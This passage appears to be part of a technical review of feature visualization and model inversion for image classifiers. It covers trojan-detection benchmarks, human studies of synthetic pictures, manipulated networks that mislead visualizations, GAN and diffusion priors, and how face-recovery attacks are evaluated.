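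Tagade and Rumbelow deliberately chose a weak prior for their entry, Prototype Generation. They optimized pixels with only light penalties and random transformations, because a stronger prior might add plausible features that the network had not learned. Their pictures tended to show the ordinary features of the class more than the trigger. For example, a picture can activate the "cicada" neuron by showing cicadas, without the trigger, a fork. Changing the objective from the raw class score to cosine similarity reduced this problem but did not remove it.

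The competition also asked the teams to identify four secret object triggers, by any means. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The Prototype Generation team got three right and guessed "Christmas tree" for the potted plant. Yun's team got all four, and an entry that used SNAFUE got one. Prototype Generation ranked last among the featured entries but did much better on this task, perhaps because the team knew how to read its pictures. TextCAVs, the only other entry to identify all four, makes no pictures and instead lists the words that affect the altered network's answer more than a normal network's.

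### What people learn from the pictures

Trojans are artificial, so other studies tested whether synthetic pictures help people predict how an ordinary network responds to ordinary photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared direct visualizations with real photographs that strongly activate the same channel of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). The visualizations came from the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues.

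In each trial, a participant saw reference pictures for one channel and then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. One of the two caused a very high activation and the other a very low one. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. They did little better than chance without references. Participants who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

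The main experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 gave similar results and showed no significant difference between experts and people with no experience of such networks. When participants saw a single strongly activating image instead of nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs. Choosing channels that Olah and colleagues had considered especially interpretable made no significant difference.

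However, participants can do well on this task with a wrong explanation of the channel. Suppose a channel responds only to branches, but most of the photographs that strongly activate it also show birds. A participant who concludes that it detects birds will still usually choose the right photograph, because the test photographs contain the same correlation. The task therefore does not test whether synthetic pictures are better at separating the bird from the branch, as they are supposed to be.

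In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether participants could tell which part of a photograph a channel responds to. They took a photograph that strongly activates the channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If one square hides a bird and the other hides a branch, a participant has to know which of the two the channel responds to.

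The table compares the accuracy in the two studies. Guessing would give 50% in both.

| Reference pictures | Two different photographs (2020) | Two covered copies of one photograph (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

In the harder task, the photographs lost their advantage and worked only about as well as the synthetic pictures. Showing both kinds together, or blurring all but the most important part of the photographs, did not help. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, so people learned little from any of the references. The 250 online participants whose answers counted in the five conditions were probably trying, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

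A square of fixed size is crude because it may cover part of the branch along with the bird, in which case neither copy separates the two cleanly. The result also depends on the method of making the pictures. In the similar test that Fel and colleagues ran on output neurons, people did better with MACO's pictures than with Fourier pictures.

Neither study included GAN-based pictures. Like photographs, they might do well in Borowski and colleagues' task because they reproduce correlations that the test photographs also contain. In the covered-copy task, a branch or lawn added by the generator could lead people to the wrong answer. Accuracy in the easier task would therefore be weak evidence that a generator adds nothing of its own.

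### Pictures that the network processes differently

A direct search can produce a misleading picture even though no generator is involved. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by building networks that behave normally on photographs but give arbitrary visualizations. In one example, a neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for its preferred image finds a donut. The trick needs a small circuit:

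1. A classifier inside the network decides whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image.
2. If the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the activation of an existing feather neuron and blocks that of a donut neuron.
3. If the input is a synthetic image, it does the reverse.
4. The final neuron outputs whichever activation gets through.

The search begins with random noise, which the classifier labels synthetic, so every step makes the image more like a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits for the whole last layer of Inception V1, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations of its neurons show the Mona Lisa. With a different method that needs no classifier, they gave all 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

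A GAN-based search would be harder to fool in this way if its pictures were realistic enough for the classifier to label them as photographs. This is an argument for a learned prior, which keeps the search near images on which the network behaves as it does in normal use. But a generator could also hide the neuron's real response to synthetic donuts. Geirhos and colleagues tested only direct methods, so their experiments don't support either possibility.

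Few people would build such a network on purpose, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar separation in an ordinary Inception V1. They visualized output neurons and compared each earlier layer's activations for these pictures with its activations for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of two photographs of different classes. In a layer where a visualization of "cat" scored 0, it would be no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an airplane is.

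The visualizations' similarity scores stayed close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how a network processes natural images. That seems too strong if it means that the pictures contain no useful information, since people in the study by Borowski and colleagues did much better with them than by guessing. A picture of twenty cat eyes could activate earlier layers very differently from a photograph of a cat and still correctly show that eyes raise the class score. The result does show that a visualization can reach a high score through unusual activations in earlier layers.

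Passing this check would not prove that a picture is faithful. A program that ignored the target network and returned a realistic GAN picture of a cat for the "cat" neuron would probably score well, because the network would process the picture much like a photograph. GAN-based methods have an advantage on this measure whether or not the details in their pictures come from the target network. Geirhos and colleagues themselves call the check necessary but not sufficient.

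Geirhos and colleagues also prove a general limit on what an extreme image can show. Suppose a network's input is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1, and its score is lowest, 0, for black and highest, 1, for white. The two extreme images would be the same whether a mid-grey pixel scored almost 0 or almost 1. The best guess for the mid-grey score is therefore 0.5, which can be wrong by nearly 0.5. They show that the same problem holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions known only to rise steadily as their inputs rise. A perfect search, with or without a generator, would not remove this limit.

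They therefore recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at real examples as well. Someone who controls the network can manipulate the real examples too, by changing which photographs activate a neuron most.

### Checks a user can run

Someone who has only a trained network and a picture cannot plant triggers in advance, but four checks can help show where the picture's content came from.

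A user can **change the generator**, running the same search with generators trained on different picture collections. In the earlier example with the score s = 2a, a generator whose two pixels have a correlation of 0.9 gives the picture (2, 1.8), while one whose pixels are uncorrelated gives (2, 0). Only pixel b changes, which correctly suggests that its value comes from the generator. In practice, different starting points can also change the details, so a user should repeat the search several times with each generator before drawing that conclusion.

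Content that stays the same is harder to interpret, because most collections of photographs show lawn mowers on grass. Published support for this check is limited. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that inverted four layers of CaffeNet, but they trained them all on ImageNet, so the comparison could not reveal a bias caused by ImageNet itself.

**Randomizing the target network** means replacing its learned weights with random ones and running the search again with the same generator. Anything that regularly appears in both sets of pictures cannot depend on what the network learned. In the two-pixel example with a correlation of 0.9, a network that uses only pixel a gives (2, 1.8), and one that uses only pixel b gives (1.8, 2). The pictures are almost the same even though the networks use different pixels, so most of each picture comes from the prior. Content that appears only with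 the learned weights is weaker evidence about its source, because random weights may push the search towards strange images and so change even what the generator normally adds.

Adebayo and colleagues made randomization a standard test in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced a network's answer. Nguyen and colleagues' closest equivalent was to visualize partly trained and badly trained networks. Pictures made from snapshots of CaffeNet, taken every 10,000 training steps, were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy rose. Early pictures for "swimming trunks" included people against a blue ocean, but by about step 300,000 they mainly showed the clothing. The generator had not changed, so the ocean's disappearance suggests that the target network had at least some influence on the background.

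They also trained one network on only 10% of the ImageNet photographs. It classified new photographs with 20.2% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a well-trained network, but its pictures were still recognizable. A recognizable picture is therefore not good evidence that a network has learned a class well. Similarly, Szabó and colleagues' damaged channel returned an average face.

A less drastic version of this check compares two trained networks that differ in a known way. Kazemi and colleagues did this with CLIP models trained on different data, and Nguyen and colleagues applied the same principle with altered ImageNet classes. If the generator and search settings stay the same, consistent differences between the pictures must come from the networks.

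One test is to visualize the same neuron directly, using a method that has no pretrained generator. If a feature appears in both pictures, it probably comes from the target network, because the two methods' priors are so different. Two published comparisons support this, one by Nguyen and colleagues for hidden neurons in CaffeNet and one by Szabó and colleagues for StyleGAN2 faces. Both groups found frequent agreement but relied on their own impressions.

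A feature that appears only in the GAN-based picture may still be real. In the trojan benchmark, both Fourier methods did no better than chance on object triggers, while RFLA-Perturb led most people to the right answer. Someone who trusted only the features in the Fourier pictures would have rejected the correct features. When the two pictures disagree, another test is needed to tell which is wrong.

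**Testing on real images** means adding the suspected feature to a photograph, or removing it, and measuring the target network's response. This test has the best published support because it measures the network's behaviour without a generator. Nguyen and colleagues used it on a network that classifies actions in videos. Their synthetic videos changed abruptly between frames, which suggested that the network ignored frame order. When they shuffled the frames of a real video, the classification hardly changed.

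SNAFUE automates the search for suitable photographs. In a larger experiment on a ResNet-18, Casper and colleagues made ten BigGAN patches for each intended mistake. They then searched 265,457 natural images for those with similar activations and pasted the most promising ones into photographs. They found that adding a cat could make the network classify an envelope as a carton, and that adding young children could make it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Without human help, SNAFUE also found natural images that reproduced nine such attacks from earlier research.

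The same experiment shows why a convincing GAN-based picture needs this confirmation. For 100 pairs of unrelated classes, such as a piece of clothing and a type of vehicle, the synthetic patches usually caused the intended mistake in more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural images chosen to match them did. Either SNAFUE did not find the right natural images, or the synthetic patches worked partly through fine patterns that people do not notice. If the second explanation is right, a viewer who names the object in the patch has not identified what changed the network's answer.

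A negative result does not rule out a feature either, because pasting an object into a photograph also adds edges and unnatural combinations. A user can reduce this problem by trying many photographs and pasting in an unrelated object of the same size as a control. The test also covers only features that someone already suspects. If the generator cannot draw what a neuron responds to, the picture gives no reason to test for it, so a user also needs direct visualizations and photographs that strongly activate the neuron.

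## What recovering private training images shows about generator bias

Privacy research provides known answers for checking inversion methods without tampering with the target network, as planting a trigger does. Researchers test whether a face classifier reveals what the people in its training photographs look like. They use ordinary class inversion, with a person as the class, but call it a model inversion attack. Because they have the private photographs, they can compare the result with the person's real face.

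The generator in these studies learns from separate public images, which usually show none of the people in the private photographs. In that case, a correct detail of someone's face must come from the target network or from chance. A wrong detail is harder to explain, because the generator may have added it or the target network may never have learned the right one. A classifier can tell two actors apart by their hair, for example, without using the shape of their noses. Researchers can isolate the generator's effect by inverting the same target network with generators trained on different images.

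### From pixels to generators

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, tried to recover faces from classifiers trained on 1,000 people in CelebA. They compared searching over pixels without a prior, using a generator without the target network, and using the target network to guide a search through the generator's codes. They then tested whether a second classifier, which recognized real photographs of the same people with 96% accuracy, could identify the person in each result.

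| Target network | Pixels only | Generator only | Generator and target network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The target networks assigned the pixel images to the right people, but the images, like the fooling images of 2014, showed no recognizable features. The generator alone produced realistic faces of the wrong people. Only the generator and target network together worked, so the identifying content must have come from the target network, and the generator let the search find it. These results explain why later work on recovering faces relied on GANs.

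The recovered faces still contained many errors. In a separate test of broad features, the combined search gave the right gender 74% of the time, compared with 51% for the generator alone.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison with the middle of each private photograph hidden, so the methods only had to fill in the gap. The generator alone now reached 34%, because it could continue the face from the visible parts. Adding the target network raised this to 78–82%. Without the generator-only result, a reader might credit the target network with the whole score.

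### Public images that differ from the private ones

Zhang and colleagues then varied the public images. Reducing the number of people in them from 1,000 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 6 or 7 percentage points. Replacing them with PubFig83, a collection of 13,600 photographs of 83 people, had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell from between 77% and 81% to between 48% and 56%, depending on the target network. (These tests probably also used partly hidden photographs, because the pixel search has the same scores as in that experiment.)

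PubFig83 contains more sunglasses than CelebA, and its faces are less neatly positioned. When Zhang and colleagues rotated the faces to level the eyes and cropped out the backgrounds, accuracy rose to between 66% and 70%. This recovered about half to two thirds of the loss, so much of the loss came from how the photographs framed the faces rather than whose faces they showed.

A generator can sometimes produce kinds of image that were absent from its training data. In a test with handwritten digits, the generator was trained on public images of 0 to 4, while the private images showed 5 to 9. The GAN-based search reached 80% accuracy, compared with 40% for the pixel search. However, digits share many strokes, and Zhang and colleagues had added blends of existing digits to the public images.

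Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) tested a greater mismatch in *Plug & Play Attacks*. They inverted the same classifiers with two StyleGAN2 generators, one trained on FFHQ's photographs and the other on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from artworks. The table gives the range of accuracy across three target networks.

| Private photographs | FFHQ generator | MetFaces generator |
|---|---|---|
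| FaceScrub (actors and actresses) | 93–95% | 73–80% |
| CelebA | 73–83% | 31–40% |

The MetFaces generator revealed characteristic features of some people but failed for others. Struppek and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of variety in the artworks. MetFaces differs from FFHQ in both style and size, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

Even the FFHQ generator probably could not reproduce the private photographs. It generates whole heads with backgrounds, whereas FaceScrub and CelebA mostly show the face itself. The recovered images therefore have to include hair, clothing and scenery that were absent from the target network's training images. Such an image would fail a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the private photograph, but a person could still recognize the face.

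Struppek and colleagues left out a common penalty that uses the GAN's discriminator to keep results close to the generator's training images. When they added it in one test, accuracy fell from 94% to 79%, while realism, as measured by FID, improved slightly, from 46.3 to 45.6. This is consistent with a weighting error in which the penalty pulls the search towards faces typical of the generator's public training images.

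*MIRROR*, by An, Tao and colleagues, searches a StyleGAN trained on CelebA for likenesses of people who do not appear in CelebA. As a baseline, it also picks the CelebA photograph with the highest score for each person, which shows how much of a likeness the public collection could provide by itself. The paper reports that this baseline, and a similar one that picks from randomly generated faces, did better than earlier inversion methods in most cases.

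In a user study, people preferred MIRROR's face to the chosen CelebA photograph about 69% of the time. In the other 31%, they preferred the photograph, even though it showed someone else. Part of a convincing inverted face's likeness may therefore come from a similar-looking person in the generator's training set.

An and colleagues also tried generators trained on other subjects. With a generator trained on painted portraits, the results looked like portraits of the right people, so the target network evidently determined much of the face, while the painted style came from the generator. They also used a generator trained on cats to invert a classifier that recognized cat breeds and two kinds of tiger. The resulting tigers had roughly the right fur colours and patterns but looked partly like house cats. Someone who didn't know the generator was trained on cats might have concluded that the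 classifier confused tigers with cats.

### Widening the generator's range

One response to mismatch is to search over the activations of a layer inside the generator instead of over its input code. This can reach more images, because a search over codes is limited to activations that some code produces. Suppose the early layers turn a code z into two activations, (z, z), and the later layers copy each activation to one pixel. Changing z produces only images whose two pixels are equal, while changing the activations separately can produce any two-pixel image. Bau and colleagues had used this kind of search to test which photographs a GAN could reproduce.

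*A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, by Qiu, Fang and colleagues, applied the idea to private faces with a method called IF-GMI. The method first adjusts the code, then the intermediate activations, but keeps the activations within a set distance of their starting values. For example, if the total change is limited to 1, a search that starts from (2, 2) can reach (2.5, 1.5) but not (4, 0).

The table compares IF-GMI with Plug & Play Attacks, which searches only StyleGAN2's codes. Each cell gives the Plug & Play result first and IF-GMI's second. FID here measures distance from the private photographs, so lower is better.

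| Private photographs, target network | Generator | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 96.2% / 97.9% | 41.7 / 40.6 |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | MetFaces | 62.8% / 94.9% | 62.5 / 68.1 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | FFHQ | 80.6% / 91.2% | 40.4 / 30.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | MetFaces | 39.6% / 78.4% | 74.0 / 74.5 |

The gains were largest with MetFaces, as one would expect if the generator's narrow range had limited the search. But its images became less like the private photographs, as measured by FID, for four of the five target networks that Qiu and colleagues tested it on. With FFHQ, which was already a better match, both accuracy and FID improved.

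Searching through too many of the generator's layers makes the pictures less realistic. The later layers control fine details, and Qiu and colleagues warn that a search that includes them can overfit to the target network and produce unrealistic faces. In one of their trials, accuracy was highest when the search included three sets of intermediate activations. The distance limit mattered much less, since removing it in another test only lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 94.5% and barely changed the FID.

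This drawback arises because the search can change individual pixels more freely the closer the adjustable layer is to the output. The method then becomes more like direct inversion, and fooling images become possible again.

*Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the images from a first round of inversion as substitutes for the private photographs, and fine-tunes the generator to produce similar images more often. This should mainly reduce weighting errors, by making the right kind of face more probable. But if the first round gives a person the wrong nose, fine-tuning makes the generator more likely to produce that nose again.

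Some gradient inversion methods also widen the range of images the generator can produce, because even a detailed weight update cannot make it produce an image outside that range. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the generator's weights as well as its code, and GIFD (2023) searches its intermediate activations. GradViT avoids the generator's limits by adjusting pixels directly.

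### Successes that do not look like the person

All the accuracy figures so far come from a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target network. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, examined whether the faces this classifier accepts look like the right people. They report results for 27 combinations of inversion method, network and image collection, and count 71,880 recovered images in 26 of them.

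Ho and colleagues checked each image with Gemini 2.0, a model that takes both pictures and text. They gave it the recovered face and four real photographs of the person, and asked whether they showed the same individual. They calculated the second classifier's **false-positive rate** as the share of the images rejected by Gemini that the classifier accepted.

In the 23 setups without a privacy defence, this false-positive rate ranged from 41% to 99%. It is a share of the images Gemini rejected, not of the reported successes. For example, when Ho and colleagues ran Plug & Play Attacks on a ResNet-18, Gemini accepted about 28 of every 100 images and rejected the other 72. The second classifier accepted about 27 of the 28 and about 65 of the 72, so the false-positive rate was 90%. About 65 of the 92 reported successes, or 70%, were therefore false by Gemini's standard.

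The second classifier accepted good and poor likenesses at almost the same rate, so its acceptance was only weak evidence of resemblance. The problem also occurred with images other than faces, with false-positive rates of 61% for dog breeds and 58% for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of everyday objects and animals.

The first of two plausible explanations is that the classifiers share a shortcut. Struppek and colleagues point out that a target network needs to learn only the combination of features that distinguishes one person from the others. If only one actor in the collection has both round glasses and a grey beard, two classifiers may learn to recognize him by those features alone. The search then returns a face with the glasses and beard, and the generator fills in a stranger's eyes, nose and jaw. Both classifiers identify the face as the actor's, although people who know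 him would not recognize it.

The other explanation is that the images contain patterns that the classifiers respond to but that are meaningless to people. Ho and colleagues compare the false positives to Type I adversarial examples, which look very different from the original to a person but get the same label from the classifier. Such images often transfer between networks trained on similar data for the same task. A 2025 study by Peng and colleagues found that a generator can follow only a small part of the target network's gradient, so it blocks much of this patterning. The patterns that get through may still be enough to fool a second classifier.

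As evidence for this second explanation, Ho and colleagues took FFHQ photographs and labeled each as a random person from the private collection. The second classifier accepted less than 1% of these false matches, compared with 74% to 98% of the recovered faces that did not resemble their targets.

This shows that the search caused the high acceptance rate, but not whether it did so through adversarial patterns or shared shortcuts. A random photograph is unlikely to show the right glasses and beard, whereas the search favours those features. A fairer control would use real photographs that the target network misclassifies as the person, like those in An and colleagues' baseline. If the second classifier accepted these photographs nearly as often as it accepted the recovered faces, shared visible features could explain most of the effect.

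A false positive can still be useful for interpretability. A face with the right glasses and beard but the wrong nose accurately shows what the target network uses, as long as nobody concludes that it also uses the nose. But if the classifiers accept the face because of invisible patterns, even the glasses and beard may be irrelevant. The same doubt applies to the scores for MACO and Plug-In Inversion, which also depend on other classifiers recognizing the images.

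The second classifier can also rank methods wrongly. Ho and colleagues compared defences that make a ResNet-101 reveal less about its training photographs. One defence keeps the early layers fixed during training, and two others remove some of the network's connections. By the second classifier's count, attacks succeeded less often against the first defence (34%) than against the other two (43%), but by Gemini's count they succeeded more often (25%, compared with 18% and 19%).

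### A multimodal model as judge

Gemini's training differs greatly from the target network's, so the two are less likely to share shortcuts. On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini recognized 94% of the true matches and wrongly accepted 4% of the false ones. It was less reliable on recovered faces. Four people examined 300 of these, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the faces that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected.

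These mistakes matter when most of the faces are poor. Gemini accepted 28% of the images in the ResNet-18 example. If it accepts 95% of true matches and 23% of the rest, about 8% of the images would be true matches. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from a small sample that left out the doubtful cases, but it suggests that Gemini's count could be too high.

In another comparison with human judgments, the false-positive rate was 15% for Gemini and 44% for the second classifier. Ho and colleagues do not explain why Gemini's rate differs from the earlier 23%. The second classifier's rate is also lower than in most of the setups that used Gemini's answers as the reference, perhaps because the sample was different. The human comparison supports the claim that Gemini is the better judge, but gives less support to figures as high as 99%.

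Gemini's overall success rates were fairly stable. For the ResNet-18 example, the rate averaged 29% across three wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and was also 29% with Gemini 2.5. The overall rates could agree even if the answers for individual faces did not. Gemini may have been trained on many photographs of the actors in FaceScrub, so it might do worse with people who are not famous.

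Human studies can also mislead if the question is too easy. In one of An and colleagues' tests, people saw a recovered face and had to pick the right person from five photographs. They were correct 96% of the time when the other four photographs showed random people, 89% when those four looked similar to the right person, and 79% when the target network had mistaken all four for that person. The first two versions of the test had only nine participants each. A recovered face can also look more like the right person than the other four without being a good likeness, so these percentages do not contradict Gemini's much lower success rates.

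### Generator mismatch measured by resemblance

Ho and colleagues' results also allow a new estimate of how much a mismatched generator matters. In seven comparisons, they attacked the same CelebA classifier with the same method, once with a generator trained on other people in CelebA and once with one trained on FFHQ. Switching to the FFHQ generator lowered the average success rate from 86% to 64% when measured with the second classifier, and from 73% to 44% when measured with Gemini. The drop was larger with Gemini in six of the seven comparisons, so the usual measure, the second classifier, probably understates the effect of the generator's training data.

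FFHQ has more than twice as many images as the public part of CelebA and is more varied in age, ethnicity and background. The generator trained on it still gave worse results, which suggests that similarity to the private photographs can matter more than the size or variety of the public dataset.

Some of the benefit of searching intermediate activations also remained when Gemini judged the faces. With the FFHQ generator and a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, Gemini accepted 34% of IF-GMI's faces, compared with 28% for Plug & Play Attacks. With the MetFaces generator, the second classifier accepted 72.5% of IF-GMI's faces (Qiu and colleagues had reported 94.9%), while Gemini accepted only 1.56%.

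Most of IF-GMI's apparent success with MetFaces may therefore have come from images that classifiers recognise as the target person without looking like them. But Gemini may have rejected some good likenesses because they looked like paintings, since its instructions were to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and did not mention artistic style. People could check how many good likenesses it rejected by comparing the same images with the private photographs, ignoring style.

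## Diffusion models in place of GANs

If a GAN cannot produce the right image, searching its codes for longer does not help, and widening the range of images it can produce can bring back fooling images. A diffusion model is also a learned prior, but it has no such hard limit on the images it can produce. Researchers have used diffusion models for activation maximization and feature inversion.

### How a target network can steer noise removal

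A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. To train one, a program mixes photographs with random noise:

noisy image = √r × photograph + √(1 − r) × noise.

Here r ranges from almost 1 (a nearly clean photograph) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise), and a network learns to predict the noise in each mixture. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves the noisy image slightly towards the estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. To steer this process, the program also passes each estimate through the target network. It uses backpropagation to find which changes to the noisy image would raise the chosen activation, and makes a small change in that direction before continuing.

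A GAN search can only find images that the generator can produce, and DGN-AM's generator makes each image from only 4,096 numbers. A diffusion model that works on pixels starts from a separate random number for every value in the image, so in principle it can produce any image. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, are more limited because they remove noise from a compressed code, which a decoder then turns into an image.

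A GAN's prior limits the search to a fixed range of images, whereas a diffusion model's prior competes with the target network's gradient at every step. A large enough gradient can make the image look unnatural. With a weaker gradient, the model still favours images like its training photographs, so weighting and filling-in errors remain possible.

A GAN produces an image in one pass, while a diffusion model needs one for each step. However, the steering happens during those steps, so one run can replace the hundreds of repetitions in a GAN search. Zhou and colleagues report that their diffusion method takes 96 seconds per image on one H100 graphics processor, twice as long as MACO. They did not test a GAN-based search, so their results do not show how diffusion and GAN priors compare in speed or quality.

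### EnergyDPS step by step

The method is called energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling (EnergyDPS). It is meant to draw images from the distribution that multiplies the prior by exp(β s(x)), where s is the activation of the chosen feature. Each image takes these steps:

1. Start with an image x of random noise.
2. The diffusion model estimates the clean image x̂ behind x.
3. The program computes the ordinary next image by mixing x with x̂ and adding fresh noise.
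4. The target network processes x̂, which gives the activation s(x̂).
5. Backpropagation through the target network and the diffusion model gives the gradient of s(x̂) with respect to x.
6. The program multiplies this gradient by β and a step size, and adds it to the image from step 3.
7. The result becomes the new x, and the program returns to step 2 until the last noise level.

If the activation exceeds a chosen cap, the program skips steering for that step. The method works with any differentiable score and doesn't require further training of the diffusion model.

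Using x̂ makes the sampling approximate, because x̂ is an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and an average can score differently from the images in it. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and a neuron responds only to values above 1.5. The estimate is 1, which does not activate the neuron, although half of the possible images would. Zhou and colleagues prove that a suitable correction at each noise level would make the sampling exact. Learning that correction would require training another model for every feature and every β, so they accept the approximation.

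In a two-dimensional test with an exactly known prior, EnergyDPS stayed closer to the prior than either selecting the highest-scoring points or optimizing with a penalty did at the same average score. But the penalty only rewarded a large second coordinate, so the optimization was likely to fit the prior badly.

Even exact sampling would allow filling-in errors. In the earlier example with the score s = 2a, which ignores pixel b, and a correlation of 0.9 between the pixels, the average picture for β = 1 would still be (2, 1.8). The gradient in step 5 helps explain how b becomes bright. If r = 0.5 and the diffusion model fits the prior exactly, that gradient is about (1.06, 0.80), whereas the target network's gradient is (2, 0). Because the pixels are correlated, brightening b in the noisy image raises the diffusion model's estimate of a, so the steering brightens both pixels.

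### Steering by text prompts

Two earlier methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, also use diffusion models but adjust a text prompt instead of the image. According to Zhou and colleagues, DiffExplainer (Pennisi and colleagues) optimizes a few vectors that take the place of words after "photo of", while DEXTER (Carnemolla and colleagues) searches for actual words.

Zhou and colleagues object that prompts mainly steer towards things that language can describe. A feature may respond to a kind of curve or texture that has no name, and a method that works through prompts can then miss it. They support this with an inequality. Let q* be the distribution that reaches a required average score while staying as close as possible to the prior p. If a prompt produces a distribution q with at least the same average score, then

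KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q*‖p) + KL(q‖q*).

If no prompt can produce q*, every prompt that reaches the score produces a distribution further from the prior than necessary. The inequality does not show how much further for any real feature. Its proof uses nothing specific to language, so the inequality applies to any method that can produce only some distributions of images.

The evidence is stronger against DEXTER than against DiffExplainer. For a feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached 16.53, slightly more than EnergyDPS (15.81), so using a prompt did not prevent it from activating the feature, but its images were harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues ran both rival methods themselves, and they concede that prompts are less limiting when the target is a class output, which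 a prompt can usually name.

### Ratings for 100 DINOv3 features

The main test used a convolutional version of DINOv3, a network trained on unlabelled images. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, Zhou and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one of DINOv3's layers. This second network represents the activations at each position with a small number of features, here 64, from a much larger set. They then visualized 100 features chosen at random from those with high activations.

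They tuned each method so that its pictures activated a feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most. Raters saw four pictures per feature, without being told which method made them, and described what the pictures had in common. They also rated how clear the shared concept was, from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear). QualiCLIP and NRQM measure image quality automatically, and higher values are better.

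| Method | Average activation | Human rating | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 2.92 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

There were only four human raters, and the published averages match the scores of just three. The averages over all four are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. All four raters and two AI models put EnergyDPS first, but its lead varied greatly. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

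The comparison with MACO is also uncertain because Zhou and colleagues may not have tested the original method. They expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a search over pixels that rewards stability under simple transformations, whereas Fel and colleagues' method searches only over phases.

The automatic scores depend only on the picture, so they measure its realism but not its faithfulness to the feature. A good photograph of something the feature ignores would score well. The human ratings have a related weakness, because nobody knows what these features actually respond to. If a feature responded to lawn mowers and the diffusion model put grass in all four pictures, the shared concept might be even clearer, but the raters could not tell that the grass was irrelevant.

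Generating several pictures for a unit can at least show that it has no single clear meaning. Zhou and colleagues also used EnergyDPS to visualize 100 individual neurons and asked GPT-5.4 to rate the results. Neurons averaged 2.24 and sparse-autoencoder features averaged 2.90, with 28% of neurons and 74% of features passing a threshold of 2.5. The four pictures for a neuron often emphasized different textures or fragments of objects, so the natural-image prior did not always make an ambiguous unit look coherent.

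### How much the diffusion model contributes

The main experiment used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the images for the sparse autoencoder. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues replaced this model with one trained only on 70,000 face photographs from FFHQ. QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479, while NRQM hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74). They conclude that a narrow or biased prior can distort the pictures. These scores probably understate the problem, because a realistic face can score well even when the feature responds to hearts or wings. Human ratings of the same pictures would have been more informative.

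Another experiment varied the steering strength for a feature that appears to respond to heart shapes. The kernel inception distance (KID) measures how far a set of images is from a reference set, here images drawn from the diffusion model without steering.

| Images | Average activation | KID |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Weak steering | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium steering | 10.28 | 49.5 |
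| Strong steering | 16.17 | 64.7 |

The steering clearly changes what the model generates. The distance alone does not show whether the change is good or bad, because a set of natural photographs of hearts would also be far from a random sample of ImageNet-like images.

Comparing images at different activation levels can also help interpretation. Images that weakly activated one feature showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball, while images that strongly activated it consistently showed a tennis ball. The feature therefore probably responds to the court itself, rather than the court being just scenery that the diffusion model added around a ball. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations could have missed this.

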